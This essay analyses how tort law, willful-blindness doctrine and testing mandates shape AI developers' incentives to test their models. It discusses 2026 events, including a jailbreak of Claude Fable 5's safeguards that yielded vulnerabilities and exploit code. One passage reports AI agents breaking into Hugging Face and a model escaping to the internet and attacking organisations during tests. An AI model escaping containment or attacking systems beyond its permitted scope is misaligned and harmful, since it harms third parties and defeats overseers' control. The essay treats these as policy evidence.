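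If a finding adds nothing to the victims' case, the developer tests, as before. Now suppose that a finding doubles the share of the harm that it expects to pay, from 20% to 40%. The partial safeguard would then leave it with $100 million of expected damages, or $120 million in all, so the $100 million fix would be cheaper. A test that might lead to that expense is no longer worth running:

| | A finding adds nothing to the victims' case | A finding doubles what they recover |
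|---|---|---|
| **Expected cost of testing** | $9m | $12m |
| **Expected cost of not testing** | $10m | $10m |
| **What the developer does** | Tests, and adds the partial safeguard if it finds a danger | Doesn't test |
| **Expected harm to the public** | $25m | $50m |

The second column has the same figures as the critics' example, but here a rule of evidence has the effect that the mandate had there. Strict liability would bring the test back only if it raised the share to more than 24% for a developer that hadn't tested. It might do that because victims would no longer have to prove a lack of care, but it might not if they couldn't prove causation without the developer's files.

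If the law requires the deep test, a developer that finds the danger will choose the full fix, because the finding makes the partial safeguard too risky in court. The expected harm then falls to zero. If findings did not increase liability, the developer would run the same test but buy only the partial safeguard, leaving $25 million of expected harm. The legal risk that discourages voluntary testing therefore leads to better safeguards once testing is mandatory. The mandate still has to be enforced, and the state laws' maximum fine for a first violation is again too low to do that.

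Weil's near-miss damages don't remove the problem, although they need no proof of malice. In AXRP's 2024 interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explains that juries would ask how large a risk the developer should have recognized when it deployed the system. Internal tests would be obvious evidence. A result suggesting a 2% chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe, instead of 0.2%, would raise the total in his example from $2 billion to $20 billion. A reassuring result would lower it. Whether a developer gains by testing would then depend on what juries assume about developers without test results, much as a seller's decision to test depends on what buyers infer when a seller discloses no results.

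Courts could also make ignorance more expensive for developers. Weil doubts that negligence law does this well. As Ramakrishnan reports his argument, someone injured by an undertested model has to prove both that the developer should have tested it further and that the extra testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have withheld the model. The second point is hard to prove because nobody ran the test and nobody fully understands the model.

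Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rules of proof in such cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Courts could reason the same way about a missing safety test, but it is not yet known whether they will.

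Legislatures could go further without requiring tests. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that lose a lawsuit and didn't make a reasonable effort to discover the harm or didn't hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors of a company that hadn't hired investigators could be personally liable. These measures would raise the cost of not testing shown in the table, but he doubts they would be enough, especially for harms whose damages exceed what a developer can pay.

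### Records that companies prefer not to keep

Ramakrishnan covers both investigation and disclosure. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) concentrate on what companies write down. They respond to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of AI's risks before regulating it. They argue that developers hold much of the evidence and, without a duty to document dangers, benefit from suppressing it.

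They quote a 2016 guide from the legal website FindLaw, which warns companies that an engineer's well-meant email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later hurt the company in court. This is decent evidence that lawyers give such advice, though one guide can't show how often companies follow it.

They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California case, as a precedent for companies losing in court because they discussed risks internally. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and Richard Grimshaw, her 13-year-old passenger, suffered severe burns. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1981. Ford's crash tests had revealed the fuel system's weakness,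 and the court treated them as evidence that the company knew about it.

Ford was punished in *Grimshaw* for what it did after its crash tests. If it had fixed the fuel system, the same results would have made it look careful. But a manufacturer could conclude from the case that crash tests are dangerous to have on file. Without the tests, Grimshaw could still have argued that the design was defective, but he would have found it harder to show that Ford had knowingly left it that way, and punitive damages made up more than half of what he won.

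Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that would produce more evidence, including internal risk assessments, assessments by independent third parties, and incident reports. They also suggest letting courts compare a developer's documentation with that of its competitors. This comparison bears most directly on developers' ignorance of their own models, because a developer with no documentation would have to explain why its competitors had so much. It would work only if at least some competitors tested seriously.

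The risk assessments on the list matter more for this purpose than the record-keeping, because a developer could record everything it learned and still choose easy tests.

### Meta's research on young users

Without any testing mandate, Meta, then called Facebook, studied how its products affected teenagers. It later paid heavily in litigation over harm to young users. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had taken from the company. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It also said that on the other eleven issues in the survey, more of the girls affected thought Instagram helped than thought it did harm.

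State attorneys general announced an investigation that November, and dozens of states sued in 2023, citing Meta's internal research among their evidence.

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company's lawyers limiting research after the leak. They said Meta encouraged researchers on sensitive subjects to involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would keep the work confidential, and to describe findings more vaguely. Much of the dispute concerned children using virtual reality. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, alleged that a manager had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother.

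Meta denied suppressing research and said its critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division, including some on young people's safety. It also pointed out that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

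In court filings made public that November, plaintiffs claimed that Meta had ended a project in 2020 after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta said it had stopped because the study's method was flawed. If the plaintiffs are right, Meta was already avoiding unwelcome research before the leak.

The cases became expensive in 2026. By July, Meta was appealing a Los Angeles verdict (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August, a New Mexico court ordered it to pay $567 million to address harm to young people (CBS News, *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M*). Later that month, it settled with 47 states and promised stronger protections for children. PBS News reported the settlement as $17 billion (*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*,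 2026), while The Guardian reported it as "up to" $17 billion (*Meta settles major US trial over teen social media addiction*, 2026). In October, during jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, Meta settled with the teenage plaintiff, which left Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

If the employees' account is accurate, Meta is an example of what Ramakrishnan fears, a company restricting research because of what outsiders might do with the results. A testing mandate can't have been the cause. The account is also hard to reconcile with his argument that negligence law helps a company's lawyers make the case for more testing, because it describes Meta's lawyers arguing for less.

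But the 2021 leak led to newspaper stories and congressional hearings as well as lawsuits, and nobody outside Meta can tell which of them worried the company most. Nor can outsiders tell from the settlements how much the internal research raised the amounts. The figure of 180 studies leaves out proposals that researchers dropped or never made, so it can't be used to determine whether lawyers blocked the important ones. And because nobody required Meta to study teenagers, it's impossible to tell from this case whether a requirement would have produced better research or just more cautious reports.

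Meta was at least studying its own users, whose satisfaction affects its revenue, whereas a frontier developer that tests whether its model can help someone make biological weapons is mostly protecting people who don't use its products.

### Tests that the law doesn't name

Critics can accept that lawsuits discourage testing and still doubt that mandates would fix the problem, because a mandate compels only the tests it names. Weil (2025) gives them some support in *The Case for AI Liability*, arguing that companies under prescriptive rules have little reason to do more than the rules require.

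In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) had raised a similar concern about an early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. That version would have exempted a developer from the bill's main safeguards if the developer could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities. A developer that reached the wrong conclusion reasonably and in good faith would not have broken the law. Weil objected that this put too much weight on judging whether the developer's conclusion was reasonable. Such an exemption rewards developers for tests that find nothing, so its effect depends largely on how strictly the word "reasonable" is enforced.

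Lawsuits could keep developers under pressure to test more than a mandate requires. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that courts usually treat obeying a regulation as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Weil wants any new AI statute to state that it leaves people's right to sue intact. But this approach relies on liability to encourage extra testing, and Ramakrishnan's main complaint is that liability discourages it.

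Supporters of mandates have a better answer, which is to let outside evaluators choose their own tests. A developer can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about, or prevent a finding by deciding not to look. Ramakrishnan wants independent firms or government officials to have legal power to check that developers are investigating properly. Casper and colleagues would require third-party evaluators to report their access and methods as well as their findings. They compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that none fully required such assessments, though China, the EU and South Korea partly did.

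Today's evaluators would need more independence to play this role. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading evaluation groups and make up much of their staff. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still have a financial stake in their old employers. The groups also depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models, so an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get to test that developer's next model. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure.

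The right would have to cover more than the public version of a model. Legislators who don't know which tests matter can still require developers to give evaluators a version without safeguards, enough time to work with it, and the results of the developers' own tests.

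## The argument that developers need the knowledge anyway

In the worked examples, a developer runs a deep test only when the legal cost of a finding is low enough. Real companies have other reasons to test, because they need to know what a model can do before they sell it, use it in their own work or decide how closely to guard it. If those reasons are strong enough, neither mandates nor lawsuits will much change how thoroughly they test.

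Much of the evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's own accounts of why it tests its models, and the company benefits from looking careful.

### Why a company might want to know

Better knowledge of a model can make the product less annoying to use. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in June 2026, works alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that it expected this to frustrate users. A developer with only a vague idea of what its model can do must either turn away even more legitimate customers or accept more risk.

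The risk of theft also gives developers a reason to test their models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. How much a company should spend on guarding them depends on what a thief could do with them, which the company can find out only by testing. METR's warning about harm inside the company gives a similar reason, since a developer that runs a new model on its own systems is likely to be the first to be harmed if the model misbehaves.

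Anthropic also expects other people to find problems it misses. It thinks no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it wants to work with its partners to find the serious ones before attackers do. It has set up a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. A developer gains less by skipping a test when more people are looking, because someone else will probably find the problem.

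Some of the pressure on developers to study their models comes from researchers. In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, asked AI companies to pause their research on cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who described frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers. That is some evidence that researchers want to study what models can do, but code-breaking is exciting work, and they might not push as hard to give a model another multiple-choice test about viruses.

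Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that Anthropic's reputation for safety is an asset that investors can price as the company prepares to go public. Mandatory testing would cost Anthropic relatively little, because it already tests, but would burden smaller competitors. Anthropic would therefore have a commercial reason both to test and to support a mandate. However, investors can't easily judge how thorough the testing is, so a company could earn some of the same reputation with long reports on easy tests.

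### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has already benefited from one dangerous finding. Earlier in 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Both attackers and defenders of those systems would pay a lot for such a model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos to a select group of users and later released Fable, which has the same underlying abilities but more safeguards.

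The programme for these defenders is Project Glasswing, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. When Anthropic released the next versions in June, it limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Everyone else got Fable 5. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

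None of this would have made sense if Anthropic hadn't known how good the model was at hacking. It used the finding to decide which customers could have the stronger version and where to put its engineers. The public benefited too, because defenders can fix a flaw if they find it before an attacker does.

But hacking is an unusually favourable case for this argument, because attackers and defenders want the same skill, so a developer that finds it has also found something to sell. Anthropic notes that in biology, the abilities that speed up drug discovery can also help someone develop a dangerous virus. A drug company could still buy a model for drug discovery without anyone having measured how much it helps with developing viruses.

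### The June 2026 export restriction

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government effectively took both off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

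On Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

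On Friday evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls, the rules that govern what US companies may send abroad. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the controls by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

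The finding looks minor. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

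On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to DW, Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the option of reimposing the controls.

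This penalty is hard to blame on Anthropic's willingness to test. Amazon made and reported the finding, so Anthropic couldn't have avoided it by testing less. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's response, telling Axios that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic disputes that a narrow jailbreak justified a recall and argues that the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry.

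The official explanation does not address why the government restricted only Anthropic's models when other models could reproduce the result. An administration official told Axios that the others did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Officials would have known how capable Mythos was at least partly because Anthropic had tested it and made the results public. Until Amazon's researchers tried it, at least, an equally capable but poorly tested model might have drawn less attention to its developer.

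Developers would also struggle to plan for a penalty like this one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the Commerce Department had the authority to impose it, because a person who sends a prompt receives an answer, not the weights or source code. The department had also cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries to restrict foreign nationals everywhere. If developers can't tell which findings will lead to an order, they may treat all of them as risky.

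OpenAI's experience that month fits the critics' argument better. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes another developer that showed the government what its new models could do and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. It does not name the developer, but Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day. OpenAI had told the government about its model and got a slower launch. The developer called the limited release a short-term step towards wider availability, so it may have preferred a brief delay to what had just happened to Anthropic.

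After the June order, Anthropic promised more testing, offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and assigned staff to work with the government's evaluators. We can't tell how much of the extra testing it would have done anyway, because looking for risks was one of the commitments Lutnick cited when he lifted the controls. The episode therefore gives only uncertain support to the view that companies keep looking for risks even when the findings hurt them.

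### The planned European investigations

The European Commission's case began with incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed themselves. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

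Nobody has imposed a penalty yet. If the Commission does, it will probably cite conduct as the ground. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But the AI Act exempts research activities, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these tests.

Disclosure still played a part. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the EU's AI Office sent its requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. A company could conclude that it should have disclosed more, or that it should have said nothing and hoped that the organisations it had hacked would keep quiet too. The second plan seems riskier, because a hacked organisation has its own records and its own reasons to complain.

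The Commission can impose much larger fines than those under the state laws. The maximum is 3% of a company's yearly sales, so a company with sales of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, over four times the $70 million fine in the earlier example.

But these incidents happened because the companies were testing. A developer worried about a large fine could build stronger barriers around its tests, which is presumably what the Commission wants. It could also run fewer tests of what its models do when they have the tools and freedom to attack something. Barriers cost money and can fail, whereas skipping a test saves money and removes the risk that a model will break into another company during it. If an investigation led to penalties for poor containment but no requirement to run the tests, developers could still reduce their risk of a fine by testing less.

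### The request to pause cryptography research

The findings about cryptography also came from testing unreleased models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies promptly reported them to the US government, which mentioned them in a public warning on December 2.

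VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

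VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied. But Reuters' sources, in the Geo News story, said that all three had paused, Google in November and Anthropic since October, and that Anthropic had lost nearly two months as a result. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that such decisions rightly belonged to the government.

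I think this case comes closest to what the critics describe. The companies looked, found something serious and reported it, and an agency then asked them to stop looking. The companies faced this burden because of what they found and disclosed, and no one accused them of misconduct. But the critics expect developers to choose ignorance themselves, whereas here the government made that choice, and no testing mandate was involved.

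The NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings in AI code-breaking and require security clearances for sensitive work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. The duty to share would arise when a lab made a significant finding, so a lab could avoid it by not studying cryptography. Foreign researchers might also lose access to their own work, which would make the subject less attractive to some of the people best able to study it.

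The labs still had a good reason to test their models' cryptographic abilities. They rely on the same encryption as everyone else, and after the discoveries both rescheduled their switch to the newer standards, which had been several years away, for the first half of 2027. But in its warning the government advised everyone to switch sooner, including companies that had never run such tests. Those companies got much of the benefit without paying for the research or having to pause it.

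### Harms that fall on other people

The earlier calculation can include these private benefits. A deep test had an expected cost of $12 million and could prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which the developer expected to pay a share, a. Let b be what the results are worth to the developer for its own purposes, in millions of dollars. It now tests if

b + 50a > 12

A developer that expects to pay a tenth of the harm will test if the results are worth more than $7 million to it. In the example where a mandate backfired, the developer expected to pay a fifth, so it would have kept testing if the results were worth more than $2 million. That is a small amount for a company whose models earn billions, which is a serious problem for the critics because their argument requires findings to be both expensive and nearly useless to the developer.

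However, b is the value of what the deep test adds to the tests the company would run anyway. To sell a coding assistant, a developer has to know how often it writes bad code, but not what a determined expert could get out of a version without safeguards after weeks of trying. That kind of elicitation is most useful to the company when the danger is to its own property or customers, as with theft and hacking.

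Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons mostly protects outsiders, so the developer gains little from it, and customers might notice only that the model refuses more of their questions. Developers therefore have the least private incentive to test where the harm to outsiders could be greatest.

OpenAI's biology tests on GPT-6 Astra show that developers do look for such dangers. Reputation, conscience and the prospect of regulation could all explain why, and these motives are difficult to separate from outside. Competition could also weaken them. Before California's SB 53 became law, Anthropic endorsed it and noted that it and other leading developers already followed many of the practices in the bill. It also warned that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

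Anthropic has since gone further and called for laws that would require frontier developers to test their models and submit them to independent evaluation. It has strong private reasons to test, but evidently doesn't think such reasons are enough for the whole industry. According to Fudan University, it may also like its competitors having to pay for tests that it already runs.

A company that investigates its models for private reasons doesn't always disclose what it finds. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their cryptography findings and did not publish their methods, which was sensible given what an attacker could do with them. A company that had found a biological danger could use the same justification to withhold a result that was merely embarrassing, and a regulator would need access to the test records to tell the difference.

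## Whether ignorance protects a company in court

In the worked example, skipping the deep test benefited a developer only if it expected to bear a small share of the harm. Not knowing about a danger can lower that share, but how much depends on what the plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove. A negligence claim can succeed against a developer that didn't know its model was dangerous but should have found out. Punitive damages and many criminal offences usually require proof that the defendant knew of the danger or consciously disregarded it. The doctrine of willful blindness applies to people who deliberately keep themselves ignorant, but it covers fewer cases than its name suggests.

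### Willful blindness

A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Charles Jewell and a friend $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right." Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an odd empty space but did not investigate. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment there.

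In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction of a man who said he hadn't known he was bringing drugs into the country. The law punished only people who did so "knowingly". The majority reasoned that people can know something without being certain of it, and that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. It also expected drug traffickers to take full advantage of any rule that excused deliberate ignorance.

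Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He imagined a mother in Mexico giving her child a gift-wrapped package, which the child chooses to take home unopened. He argued that the child is innocent unless it has reason to think the package probably contains drugs. The court's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, addresses this concern. Jurors must find both that the defendant was aware of a high probability that there were drugs and that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the truth. They can't convict on this basis if the defendant actually believed there were no drugs, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish."

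The Supreme Court extended the doctrine to a civil patent case in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), which the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes as a first. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer might infringe any patents, but didn't tell him the fryer was a copy. He didn't find SEB's patent. SEB sued, and one of its claims required showing that Pentalpha knew its American customers were infringing a patent.

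A lower court had ruled that deliberately disregarding a known risk was enough to make Pentalpha liable. The Supreme Court considered that standard too loose and set two requirements. The defendant must have believed there was a high probability that the fact was true, and must have acted deliberately to avoid learning it. Pentalpha still lost, because it had copied a model sold overseas, which its chief executive knew was unlikely to carry US patent markings, and the Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability."

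A developer that merely declines to run an expensive test will usually fall outside this doctrine. In the worked example, one model in ten was dangerous, so a developer that knew only this wouldn't believe its own model was probably dangerous. Even if it did, skipping a $2 million test would be weak evidence that it was avoiding the truth, because it might just have been saving money or time. By contrast, Jewell could have looked in the compartment, and Pentalpha could have told its lawyer the truth, without spending anything.

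A shallow test may be riskier than no test. Pentalpha commissioned a study but withheld the most useful fact from the person doing it. A developer does much the same thing if it strongly suspects a danger but doesn't tell outside testers that the version of the model they were given refuses dangerous requests.

Courts haven't settled how much a defendant must do to avoid the truth before they count as willfully blind. *Global-Tech* cites an Eighth Circuit decision under which ignorance is deliberate if the defendant saw facts that made a crime particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate" them. The Ninth Circuit approved a willful blindness instruction for a defendant who knew that condominium ceilings very probably contained asbestos and avoided confirming it. But those defendants already had strong signs of the truth, which a developer that has never tested its model may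 not have.

### What a developer should have known

Negligence law doesn't require the plaintiff to prove any such belief. Courts look at what the defendant knew or should have known, and lawyers call the second part constructive knowledge. *Global-Tech* distinguishes several states of mind, which a court might apply to a developer like this:

| State of mind | What the developer knew | Usual consequence |
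|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Not aware of the risk, but should have been | Compensation for victims |
| Recklessness | That there was a substantial and unjustified risk | Compensation, and punitive damages in many states |
| Willful blindness | That the danger was highly probable, and it acted to avoid confirming it | Same as actual knowledge, where courts apply the doctrine |
| Actual knowledge | That the model was dangerous | Compensation, a greater risk of punitive damages, and guilt under laws that require knowledge |

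The gap between the first row and the third is large. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could expect to prevent. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous. In the worked example, the deep test costs $2 million, the fix costs $100 million if the test finds something, and a dangerous model left alone has an expected harm of $500 million. In millions of dollars, a careful developer should therefore test if

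2 + 100p < 500p, which means p > 0.005

By that standard, skipping the test is negligent once there is more than one chance in 200 that the model is dangerous. No court has put a number on the "high probability" that willful blindness requires, but it is clearly far above one in 200. Most negligent decisions not to test would therefore not count as willful blindness.

Courts have long applied this reasoning to manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker made fatally ill by asbestos. The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had to test their products in proportion to the danger. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third)* on product liability, an influential summary of the law, says that a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal."

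The duty has limits. Courts often refuse to let plaintiffs sue solely for a failure to test. A federal court in Minnesota reasoned in *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989) that a missing test can't hurt anyone unless it leads to a bad design or a missing warning. The plaintiff also has to show what the test would have found, which is hard, for the reasons Weil gives. The duty extends only to reasonable testing, so a developer isn't responsible for missing what no available method would have revealed. Product liability rules may not apply to AI models at all, though Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, thinks courts are becoming more open to treating AI systems as products.

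Ordinary negligence law doesn't depend on that question. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider a hypothetical company that releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it, after which a criminal uses it to build a computer worm. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing law. Courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of carelessness, so a developer that skips tests its competitors run is more likely to be found negligent. If the whole industry tested less, that evidence would weaken, although a court can still find the industry's custom inadequate.

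### Harms that nobody predicted

A developer could also argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. In Abungu's example, an autonomous AI agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer would say that nobody could have predicted this particular mistake.

In most states the argument can end the case early, because a judge considers foreseeability when deciding whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care. If the case continues, a jury considers foreseeability when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the death was too remote from the carelessness. Jurors can generally find the developer careless without finding that the exact injury was predictable. For example, two drunk drivers are equally negligent even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers.

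Abungu argues that AI models are hard to predict because developers chose opaque systems, for their accuracy, over simpler ones that people can understand, and that developers shouldn't be able to use this opacity as a defence. Abungu concludes that judges should accept from the start that autonomous agents can injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and leave the details of each case to the jury.

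The claim about choice is a little strong, since none of the simpler systems Abungu mentions can do what a frontier model does. But the proposal would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant. If a judge treats a harm as foreseeable only when the developer has seen its model fail in that way, each failure found in testing makes the developer easier to sue. If the judge instead treats the general type of harm as foreseeable for every developer, testing no longer affects whether the harm counts as foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that developers' own warnings about misuse already help plaintiffs argue that it was foreseeable. For example, a developer that has published a framework about biological weapons will have trouble claiming that it did not foresee that kind of misuse.

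A jury would still see what the developer actually knew, and this matters most for punitive damages. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also tie that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. An internal report showing that executives read an alarming result and released the model anyway would be about the best evidence a plaintiff could have, as Ford's crash tests were in *Grimshaw*. California's rule therefore gives a company a reason to keep bad results from its senior staff.

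### Engineers who were told not to read patents

US patent law has had a similar incentive for decades. A company that infringes a patent owes damages even if it had never heard of the patent. A court can increase the damages to as much as triple the original amount, but generally only if the infringement was willful. That usually requires the company to have known about the patent before the lawsuit.

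In 1983, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held in *Underwater Devices v. Morrison-Knudsen* that a company with actual notice of someone else's patent had to take care not to infringe it, which included getting competent legal advice before going ahead. A company without notice had no such duty. The advice could cost $20,000 to $100,000 per patent, according to an article by patent lawyers Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri, cited in *Opinions of Counsel After In re Seagate* (2010).

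*Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (Lemley and Tangri, 2003) described how companies concluded that knowing about patents would certainly hurt them, so "ignorance is bliss." Lawyers told engineers not to read patents, even though governments grant patents partly so that others can learn from them.

The advice not to read patents seems to have been common but to have had little effect on what people read. Stanford Law School cites a survey in which 37% of researchers in electronics and software said they had been told not to read patents. But Ouellette (2017), in *Who reads patents?*, found that few researchers were deterred by fear of extra liability, and that those in biotechnology and chemistry used patents as a source of technical information more than others did. Ouellette had earlier noted, on IPWatchdog (2013), that scholars also think engineers ignore patents because they are confusing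 legal documents with little useful in them, in which case the advice makes no difference to those engineers.

The courts have changed the rule twice since Lemley and Tangri wrote. In *In re Seagate* (2007), the Federal Circuit dropped the duty to get legal advice and required patent owners seeking extra damages to prove that the infringer had acted despite an objectively high likelihood that it was infringing a valid patent. This made it less risky for a company to know about a patent, but an undeserving infringer could also escape extra damages if its lawyers came up with a reasonable defence at trial, even one it hadn't thought of when it copied the product. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016). Judges could again consider what the infringer had known and intended, and could increase damages in egregious cases.

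In *An Empirical Study*, Sandrik (2021) examined 260 final decisions on willfulness from 2010 to 2020. The share that found willful infringement rose by about 28 percentage points after *Halo*, but extra damages remained rare. Of the 110 willfulness findings that led to a ruling on damages, 70 brought an increase and only 16 the full tripling. Judges never increased damages when they found the infringer had acted in good faith, but did so in 87.5% of cases in which it had directly copied the patent. Sandrik concluded that reading patents doesn't by itself expose a company to extra damages, and that lawyers should stop advising against it. The data exclude settlements, in which companies may have paid more because they feared tripled damages.

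Patent owners have also tried to use a company's policy of not reading patents as evidence against it. In *Motiva Patents, LLC v. Sony Corporation et al* (2019), a federal court in Texas let a claim against the electronics maker HTC go ahead because HTC allegedly told its employees not to review other people's patents. The court held that this, if true, could be willful blindness. Patent Progress (2019) objected that HTC had done nothing wrong by not searching for patents because it had no duty to search.

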